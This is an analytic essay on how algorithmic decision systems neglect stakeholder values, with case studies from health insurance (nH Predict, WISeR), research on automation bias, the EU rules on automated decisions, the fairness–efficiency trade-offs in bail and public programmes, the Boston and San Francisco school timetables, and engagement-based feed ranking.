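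**Setting out several views.** The college chatbot could add a sentence about the Pell Grant to its advice. Well-off pupils would spend a few seconds reading it, and it might determine whether a poorer pupil applies. The user chooses, so the developers don't need to know who she is or how much she stands to gain. But the answers become longer, and someone who wanted a recommendation has to do more of the weighing herself. The method doesn't work when the system has to act, for instance by submitting one application. It can also give fringe opinions too much prominence, since an answer may look balanced while including views that hardly anyone in the relevant population holds.

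*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that anyone who claims to have built a pluralistic model must state whose preferences define success. If the college chatbot's developers used the preferences of their current customers, most of whom are well off, they could represent those customers perfectly and still neglect the pupils who most need to hear about the grant. Consulting the public on a model's rules could include people who aren't customers yet, but someone would have to decide whom to invite.

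## Can a human reviewer put the missing values back?

Institutions that know their automated system leaves something out often keep the system and add a person to check its output. The reviewer might notice a circumstance that no form covers and decide differently because of it. Whether this happens depends heavily on how the employer has set up the job. Some of the best-documented cases come from American health insurance, where companies use software to estimate what care a patient needs and employ clinicians to review the estimates.

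### Staying within one per cent

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home that offers rehabilitation. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days. STAT, the news site that first reported on it in 2023, wrote that it matches patients on details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.

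The prediction target is therefore how long similar patients stayed, which differs from the care this patient needs even when the estimate is accurate. If similar patients stayed 20 days on average, some may have been walking after 12 while others needed 35. Past stays also depend partly on when insurers stopped paying. A therapist who examines the patient could correct for both problems.

In 2023 naviHealth's internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days its algorithm projected, the newsletter reports. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, which gave them a strong reason not to depart from the algorithm's estimates. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. The target would leave little room even if the company applied it to a whole caseload. A case manager with 50 patients and an average estimate of 20 days would have 10 days of leeway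 in total, and one patient with a slow recovery could use it all. The company had in effect turned the algorithm's estimate into the reference point for a stability objective.

The best-known patient is Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023. UnitedHealth replied that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, not on nH Predict, which it described as a guide that helps staff tell families what assistance a patient may need. This may be literally true, since a person can sign every denial. But if staff could be punished for departing from nH Predict's estimate, the estimate could still determine the outcome.

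No court has yet ruled on that question. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the estate pursue its claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected. Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether it can proceed as a class action. Humana, another insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit.

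### Why 90 per cent reversed is not 90 per cent wrong

The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

Suppose the insurer issues 100,000 denials. On these figures, 200 patients appeal and 180 win. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 denials, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all were wrong. This is another form of the selective labels problem from the bail study, because we learn whether a denial was wrong only if somebody chooses to contest it.

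People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the reversal rate above the error rate. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have a strong case and never appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent new evidence, or the insurer may have decided that a dispute would cost more than the care.

More patients appeal in other parts of the system. In 2023 Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that offer Medicare cover, denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, so roughly one denial in ten was overturned. Federal investigators found that patients won about 95 per cent of appeals over nursing-home stays, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had handled the request. The small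 difference suggests that the problem isn't limited to one piece of software.

An insurer could estimate its error rate by asking independent doctors to re-examine a random sample of denials. With a sample of 400, the estimate would usually be within about 5 percentage points of the true rate. Without that sample, a reversal rate of 90 per cent is good reason to suspect that the first reviews were poor, but it gives no estimate of how many were wrong.

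### A programme that pays for denials

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom made doctors ask permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing this requirement, called *prior authorisation*, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud and waste, including steroid injections into the spine, skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

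Each state has one contractor, whose software helps to check the doctor's documents against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The aim, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, is automatic approval wherever possible. But CMS states that "all recommendations for non-payment are determined by appropriately licensed clinicians". Its fact sheet for doctors adds that these clinicians work for the contractors. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes Cohere Health, which runs the programme in Texas, as saying that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals".

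This looks like a sensible division of labour, since the software can say yes alone and only a person can say no. The difficulty is that the reviewer's employer earns nothing when she says yes. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment for each denial that stands, which can be written as

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × m

where B is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, d is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying in 2025, and m is a multiplier for quality. If B is $2,000 and d is 10 per cent, a contractor with a good quality score gets $450. The multiplier never falls below 0.9, so the worst possible score would still leave $405.

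CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections. A contractor earns nothing for a denial that is overturned on resubmission or appeal. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, at the contractor's expense, and CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a contract. These protections work best when doctors persist. A wrong denial would earn the contractor nothing if every doctor challenged it and won, but if only one in five did, it would earn $360 on average in the example, minus the cost of the extra reviews. CMS's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

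The warning became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records. In the first batch, about 1,000 pages, EFF found that two contractors had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. In Washington, where Virtix runs the programme, one contractor approved 47 per cent of requests up to the end of March, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. Texas officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests there succeeded at the first attempt.

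The records also describe a lot of disorder. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a decision within three. A month before the launch, Ohio's contractor told CMS that it would approve everything until its software was ready. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had demanded information or an improvement plan from at least four of the six contractors. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces some of the delays to a broken web portal in Ohio and a billing mismatch in Arizona, neither of which had anything to do with AI.

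WISeR has changed how much treatment people get. A research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by TechTarget, compared the six states with the rest of the country over the first half of 2026. Use of the targeted services fell by about 20 per cent, and use of the spinal injections by about 15 per cent, while use of services outside the programme did not change significantly. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The payment formula doesn't distinguish between them either, because it is based on avoided spending, which includes both useless operations and needed ones that patients gave up on.

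A high denial rate doesn't show whether the clinicians are deferring to the software, because many requests may have failed Medicare's rules. EFF itself says important questions about the AI systems remain open. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the programme's funding. But Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the programme, and CMS still plans to expand it.

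### Do people notice when the score is wrong?

*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points the other way, is the main reason to doubt that a reviewer protects anybody. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, others require that officials be free to overrule the system, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make a faulty tool look safe and shift the blame for its errors from the agency that bought it to the employee who reviews its output.

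Recent experiments partly support his argument. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

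In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult sound advice from a language model, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Part of that gap may be the loss of good advice, since no group worked without the model. But the gap would have been smaller if the doctors had caught every error, and their training didn't ensure that they did.

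In the hiring experiment, the suitable candidates were equally qualified, so the participants had little other information to base their choice on. Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, whose risk score was discussed earlier, have much more. They hear the caller's story and can look up the family's records, then see a score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the system display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

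The workers also seem to have restored a value that the score neglected. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. Neither study establishes that the children were better off, which would require knowing what happened in homes that nobody visited.

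Judges in Virginia put back a different value, mercy towards the young. The state gave them risk scores to help decide which people convicted of non-violent crimes could safely avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced sentences, but that judges often departed from them to treat young people more leniently. Youth raises a person's score because young people reoffend more, but many judges see it as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old.

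The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment. In simulations, judges who strictly followed the scores would have sent fewer people to prison overall but more young people. The actual judges gave up some of the tool's benefits to pursue an aim it omitted, leniency towards the young, so the overall figure alone makes their overrides look like mistakes. These results are more favourable to overriding than those from the study of bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, where most overrides only raised misconduct. The difference may be that leniency towards the young is a value many judges share and can apply deliberately, while a hunch that a particular defendant will abscond is just another prediction.

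### Choices made before the file arrives

A reviewer can only choose among the options on her screen. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use when they first assess a claim for disability benefit. Federal regulations set five steps, in which the examiner asks whether the claimant is working, whether the condition is severe, whether it is on an official list, whether the claimant could return to an earlier job, and whether he could do any other job.

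The software presents these steps as a series of screens with required fields. According to Talbert, it fixes the order in which the examiner considers the evidence and the choices available at each point. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals. In one update, the agency blocked examiners from using a particular vocational rule to decide a case, without amending the regulation. The agency said this was to prevent inadvertent use, so it may well have been correcting a common mistake. But if an examiner leaves out an argument because the form has no place for it, the form will still look complete to the judge.

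A fixed order also makes examiners more likely to treat similar claimants alike, and the research on clinicians and formulas gives good reasons to want that. Talbert makes an argument about administrative law and does not measure how many claims the software changed. He also admits that the disability tool is the harder case to make.

His stronger example comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses a risk tool when deciding whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations the tool could give. One study he cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. An officer could be as conscientious as before and still never see the recommendation that would have prompted her to release someone. Talbert wants agencies to disclose design choices like this, and to invite public comment before making changes that substantially alter outcomes or how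 officials can reason.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

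Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm". European data protection authorities have said that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 can apply even when a bank employee formally makes the final decision.

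Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

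American states have focused on insurers. A law firm's survey on Mondaq describes statutes in Maryland and Nebraska that forbid insurers to deny, delay or change care solely because of an algorithm's finding. In Arizona, clinical staff must review each denial individually and medical directors must use independent judgement. In March 2026 Indiana passed a bill that stops insurers from automatically reducing a claim to a cheaper billing code on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's record. Indiana's rule is probably the easiest to enforce, because a computer log can record whether anyone opened the patient's record, while it is much harder to prove that a medical director's judgement was independent.

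All these rules apply only when a decision is being made, so an insurer could comply with most of them and still discipline a reviewer whose patients stay too long.

### When review restores a value

Time is the simplest condition to check. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its PxDx system let doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second. At that rate, a doctor would get through 28,800 claims in an eight-hour day, compared with 60 if she spent eight minutes on each. Even a conscientious doctor could not protect patients at that speed. An agency that relies on human review could publish how long its reviewers spend on each denial.

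Reviewers also need the authority to change the outcome and an on-screen option to do so. This authority need not be unlimited, since the Allegheny workers sometimes had to persuade a supervisor and still rejected many faulty scores. Needing a supervisor's agreement may even be useful where most overrides would be mistakes.

A reviewer can add little beyond her own inconsistency unless she knows something the model doesn't. In WISeR, the patient's doctor can provide new information by asking to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition. Doctors in Arizona told reporters that they had spent over an hour on the phone trying to arrange such a conversation and then waited weeks for it. Putting enough staff on the phone line might protect their patients better than having another person sign the denial.

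Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalised. naviHealth's target put staff at risk if they departed from the estimate, and WISeR pays contractors only when their reviewers refuse a request. An employer that checks every override but no agreements creates the same pressure less visibly, because reviewers can avoid scrutiny by confirming the score. Auditing a random sample of both would remove that incentive and show whether the overrides improve decisions.

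Even with all of this in place, human review is better at handling exceptions than at correcting a flawed rule. A caseworker in the invented housing office can help household E if she has met the family and her manager trusts her. But if the office's formula ignores need, she would have to overrule it for E, F and most of the households after them, so the office should change the formula instead. The same goes for the liver score's five-year cap, which worked against a whole age group.

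## How much efficiency do stakeholder values cost?

An institution that rewrites its formula to include a neglected value usually gives up some of what the old formula maximised. When NHS Blood and Transplant revised the liver score to give cancer patients a larger share, it estimated the loss at about 5 per cent of patient-years. Losses vary widely, depending on how the designers write the value into the formula and how much less good the same resources do when they go to different people.

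### Weights, constraints and frontiers

Suppose a health service can pay for 100 home visits. A visit in town helps one person on average, while a visit in the country helps 0.6 because the nurse spends much of her time driving. If the service maximises the number of people it helps, it makes all 100 visits in town, which helps 100 people but leaves country patients with no visits.

The service could put a *weight* on country patients by counting each one it helps as v people. A country visit is then worth 0.6v and a town visit is worth 1, so country visits become the better choice when v passes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. At a weight of 1.6 the town still gets every visit, while at 1.7 the country gets them all and the number of people helped falls to 60. No weight makes a mixture of town and country visits better than sending every visit to one place.

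Real visits differ more than this, so a higher weight would normally move a few visits at a time. But some jumps remain. In the housing office example, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 replaced household F with household B. Designers who use weights should therefore run the program at several values and look at the resulting plans, because the plans are hard to predict from the weight alone.

The service could instead impose a *constraint* that at least 30 visits go to the country. The program then assigns 70 visits to town and 30 to the country, which helps 70 + 18 = 88 people. This is 12 per cent below the best total, and each further country visit lowers the number of people helped by another 0.4. Country patients can check whether the service met the minimum, which is harder to do with a weight. But the people who set the minimum may never learn how much it reduced the total unless someone runs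 the program again without it.

The third method keeps the two aims separate. The program finds every plan for which raising the total would mean helping fewer country patients, and helping more country patients would mean lowering the total. These plans form the *Pareto frontier*, and the decider picks one of them.

| Country visits | Helped in town | Helped in the country | Total helped | Loss |
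|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 15 | 85 | 9 | 94 | 6% |
| 30 | 70 | 18 | 88 | 12% |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40% |

A plan with 30 country visits that left ten town visits unused would help only 78 people. It isn't on the frontier, so the decider needn't consider it. Going from 30 to 50 country visits helps 12 more people in the country and 20 fewer in town. The decider can see this trade-off, but she still has to judge whether it is worth making.

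Frontiers become hard to use as the number of aims grows. With six aims there may be thousands of best compromises, and whoever picks a dozen to show at the meeting has a lot of influence over the result. All three methods also assume that the service can measure the value, and it can't measure everything people care about.

### When a minimum becomes the norm

Laufer and colleagues point out that optimal solutions tend to "bump up against" constraints. If a city requires a private developer to include a certain number of rent-stabilised flats, the most profitable building will probably contain exactly that number. Similarly, the home-visit program makes exactly 30 country visits, because a constraint does not rank the plans it permits.

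If the budget doubles to 200 visits, the country still gets 30, and all 100 new visits go to the town. If the service had set its minimum at 30 per cent of visits instead of 30 visits, the country would get 60.

It also matters which aim is the objective and which is the constraint. With 100 visits, the service could have reached the same plan by maximising the number of country patients helped, provided that it helped at least 88 people overall. With 200 visits, the plans differ sharply. The original version helps 170 people in town and 18 in the country, while the reversed version makes every visit in the country and helps 120 people there, well above its minimum of 88. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about city transport. A private company that maximises profit while meeting a contract's access requirements may serve poor districts very differently from a public agency that maximises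 access within a budget, although both take account of access and money.

Making a value the only objective can also go wrong. Laufer and colleagues note that a car is safest when it stays parked. Car makers advertise that they aim to build the safest car, but in practice they treat safety more like a constraint while also trying to make their cars fast, comfortable and profitable. Similarly, if the health service told its program only to help equal numbers of people in town and country, the program could meet that goal by cancelling every visit.

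### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the *price of fairness* as the share of the best attainable total benefit that a fair plan gives up:

price of fairness = (best total − total under the fair plan) ÷ best total

For the minimum of 30 country visits, this is (100 − 88) ÷ 100, or 12 per cent.

They then ask how large the efficiency loss can be under two well-known fairness standards. *Max-min fairness* makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. *Proportional fairness* selects the plan from which any change would bring total percentage losses at least as large as the total percentage gains. When the parties' maximum possible benefits differ, both standards compare them by the share of its own maximum that each receives. In the home-visit example, the visits could help at most 100 people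 in the town or 60 in the country. Both standards then give each side 50 visits, which helps 80 people, 20 per cent fewer than the maximum of 100.

For n parties who could all get the same maximum, Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the price of proportional fairness is at most

1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n

and that the price of max-min fairness is at most

1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)²

| Parties | Proportional fairness, at most | Max-min fairness, at most |
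|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

These are worst cases, and the following example reaches one of them. Two districts have 300 patients each, and the service has 600 hours. Helping a patient takes one hour in the first district and two in the second. To help the most people, the service treats all 300 in the first district and 150 in the second, for a total of 450. Max-min fairness requires 200 in each, for a total of 400, so the price is 11 per cent. Proportional fairness costs nothing here, because the plan that helps 450 people already meets it. (Moving two hours to the second district would help one more patient there and two fewer in the first, and each change is two-thirds of 1 per cent.)

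With many parties, the upper bound on the price of max-min fairness is so high because a few who need very large amounts of resources to benefit can use up what would have done much more good for everyone else. The formulas are therefore most useful for small numbers of parties, where they rule out a large loss of efficiency.

The bounds in the table don't apply to the home visits, because the two sides' maximums differ. The price of fairness there is 20 per cent, which is above both bounds for two parties. Bertsimas and colleagues give other bounds for such cases, and *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) improves on them with bounds that are exact in the worst case. The proofs also assume that any mixture of two achievable results is achievable, which is true if the service can divide its resources finely or use a lottery. Without this assumption, the price of fairness can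 come close to 100 per cent even for two parties.

A large measured loss of efficiency may still overstate what is lost by choosing a fair plan, because the most efficient plan may never have been available. Delays cost American airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had proposed many flight schedules that would reduce these costs. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, most of these schedules went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. If the people who lose from a plan can block it, the realistic alternative to a fair plan is current practice.

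### Fairness constraints in bail decisions

Measurements from real data are more informative than worst cases, although they differ from one another. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, which also supplied the data for the COMPAS comparison. The researchers trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race, and compared four rules that each jail 30 per cent of defendants.

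The first rule jails the 30 per cent with the highest predicted risk, which prevents the most violent crime. The other three do the same subject to a fairness constraint:

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime | Share of those jailed who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jail equal shares of Black and White defendants | 9% | 17% |
| Jail equal shares of those who would not commit a violent crime | 7% | 14% |
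| Jail equal shares of those with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means that the first rule would have released the person. The researchers prove that the best way to meet each constraint is to apply different thresholds to the two groups (or, for the last constraint, to each combination of race and criminal record). Because the number of jail places is fixed, jailing a low-risk defendant means releasing a higher-risk one. The constraint therefore harms both the low-risk defendants who are jailed and the victims of the extra crimes.

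Ignoring the constraints has drawbacks too. The first rule would jail 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of White ones. Among people who were not arrested for a violent crime in the following two years, it would jail 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of White ones. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that this rule is fair in one sense, since it holds everyone to the same standard of risk. So the 9 per cent is better understood as the effect of requiring equal jailing rates than as the effect of requiring fairness in general.

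The estimates rely on arrest data. If the police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the model would overstate their risk, and part of the apparent loss of efficiency would be measurement error. The estimates also take as their baseline a rule that no court used. In the New York bail study, the simulated rule reduced racial disparities and did better than the judges, so a court that adopted such a rule with a fairness constraint might still reduce crime.

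### Public programmes with almost no loss

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that making predictions fairer barely reduced their accuracy in four programmes that offer help. Johnson County in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose in California had more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect for dangerous conditions, and too few inspectors to visit them all each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find 10,000 pupils likely to drop out, from about 300,000. The fourth case was a hypothetical service that could assist 1,000 struggling appeals, based on public data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom supplies.

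The fairness standard was equal *recall*, meaning that a programme reaches the same share of those in need in each group. To meet it, the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each group while keeping the length of the list fixed. They set the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data, as an agency would have to.

Before the adjustment, the models in Johnson County reached White people in need at a rate 40 to 100 per cent higher than the rate for Black people in need. Afterwards the rates were nearly equal. *Precision*, the share of people on the list who turned out to need help, changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

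On a list of 10,000 pupils, losing one percentage point means that 100 places go to pupils who would have stayed in school anyway. But that is a small loss for closing gaps this wide. In Johnson County, where about half of those on the list went back to jail, one point would be roughly 2 per cent of the people the programme hoped to find.

### Why the measurements differ

In all these examples, meeting a fairness requirement means replacing some people on a list with others. The loss is the number of replacements multiplied by the average difference in expected benefit between those who leave the list and those who join it. For the home visits, 30 replacements at 0.4 each give a loss of 12.

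Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that their losses were small because the lists were short. When a programme can help only a few of those in need, many people just below the cut-off need help almost as much as those just above it. Suppose equal recall requires 40 replacements on a list of 500, and the people removed have a 0.50 chance of needing help while those added have a 0.47 chance. The programme would then expect to reach 1.2 fewer people in need, out of perhaps 250. In Broward County, by contrast, the rules jailed nearly a third of all defendants, and equal jailing rates meant replacing 17 per cent of those in jail, so the thresholds for the two groups had to move far apart.

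They also expect a greater loss of efficiency where a model predicts much less well for one group, since a programme would have to take in more people who don't need help to reach those who do. Their study didn't test either explanation.

The fairness standards differed too. Equal recall gives more places to a group in which more people need help, so it partly follows the predictions. Equal jailing rates apply regardless of any difference in predicted risk, and of the three constraints on bail, this one increased violent crime the most. The percentages also measure different things, since the 9 per cent is a rise in violent crime by released defendants, while the one point is a change in how many places on a list go to people who need them.

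Four programmes aren't enough to show that fairness usually reduces efficiency only slightly, and three of them came from the same team's work with government agencies. The study does show that an agency can't assume the loss is large and use that as an excuse for ignoring fairness. An agency that already has a model and past data can calculate the loss for its own list.

### The Boston school timetable

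In December 2017, Boston's school district announced new start times for 105 of its 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). It had drawn up the plan with the help of an MIT algorithm. High schools would start later so that teenagers could sleep longer, and no elementary school would finish after 4 p.m. The district also expected to save money on buses and spend it in schools.

To keep bus costs down, the district had to give many younger children earlier start times. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports that the Henderson School in Dorchester would start at 7.15 instead of 8.30, and describes the difficulty for the family of a three-year-old. The school day would also end earlier, and parents objected that they would have to pay for more after-school care. Families would therefore have paid for some of the savings on buses, and the district's accounts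 would not have recorded this.

The School Committee approved the policy on 6 December, but the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew it on 22 December. GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017) quotes him as saying that the changes "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district had held 17 meetings over 18 months, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018), but parents still complained of poor consultation. They may have found it hard to object to a general aim like more sleep for teenagers until they saw what it meant for their own child's school.

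Chang had also defended the plan as fairer. GBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that 10 per cent of White elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31 per cent of Black pupils and 27 per cent of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have started that early. This would have removed the gap by giving more children in every group an early start, which a constraint that only compares groups permits. Max-min fairness prioritises the outcome for the worst-placed group, and on this measure the plan would have left no group better off.

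Withdrawing the plan also did harm, because teenagers kept their early starts and the gap between White and Black pupils remained. Chang had presented his case for fairness to a mostly White group of parents, whose children were the least likely to start early under the old timetable. Their objections deserved an answer, but people who benefit from a timetable have a particular reason to defend it.

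The district could have added a stability term to the objective, such as a penalty for every 15 minutes that a school's start time moved. This would have accounted for the disruption that Chang later gave as his reason for withdrawing the plan. But it would also have preserved the existing gap between groups in early starts, unless the district combined it with a limit on early starts for the groups that had the most.

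San Francisco took a different approach to the same problem, using interactive tools that Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin built for its school district and described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. They started from the view that bus costs are only one consequence of a timetable, and that policymakers need time and knowledge to weigh the others and agree. According to Darden School of Business' *Optimization for school schedules*, the software searched more than a septillion options (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and produced thousands of "reasonable" timetables for policymakers to explore, which is close to showing them a Pareto frontier. The district chose one timetable for all 133 schools, introduced it in 2021 and saved more than $5 million in bus costs.

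The contrast with Boston is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the tools caused the different outcome. California had passed a law requiring later starts, so San Francisco, unlike Boston, couldn't keep its old timetable indefinitely. The published accounts also come from the researchers, one of their universities and the society that publishes their journal.

### Ranking posts by clicks or by what users say they want

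On social media, even a single user's behaviour and stated wishes can suggest different objectives. Companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, but users may engage with posts they would rather not have seen. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a post for two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's API to collect the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The table shows the difference engagement ranking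 made compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
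| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. The company could therefore see its objective rise while users got more political content they said they didn't want.

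Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by whether the participant had answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked if they wanted to see similar tweets. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the top ten by engagement. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want can therefore serve them better while neglecting a value that matters to everyone else, such as whether citizens hear from the other side.

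A small change reduced this problem. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, and the simulation had broken the ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favour of tweets without hostility to political opponents, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't show people more of their own side. The feed scored just as well on users' own answers, because only tweets with the same score changed places. Designers of other systems could look for similar ties before assuming that adding a second value must reduce the first.

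The simulation can't show how much engagement a company would lose. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A real platform could find more polite posts from political opponents. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Different rankings may also not change people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues asked people for their immediate reactions to each tweet. A 2023 field experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which they discuss, changed how the feeds ranked posts and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. But an experiment like that can't detect whether ranking gradually changes what people post, since the participants still see posts by people who write for the usual ranking.

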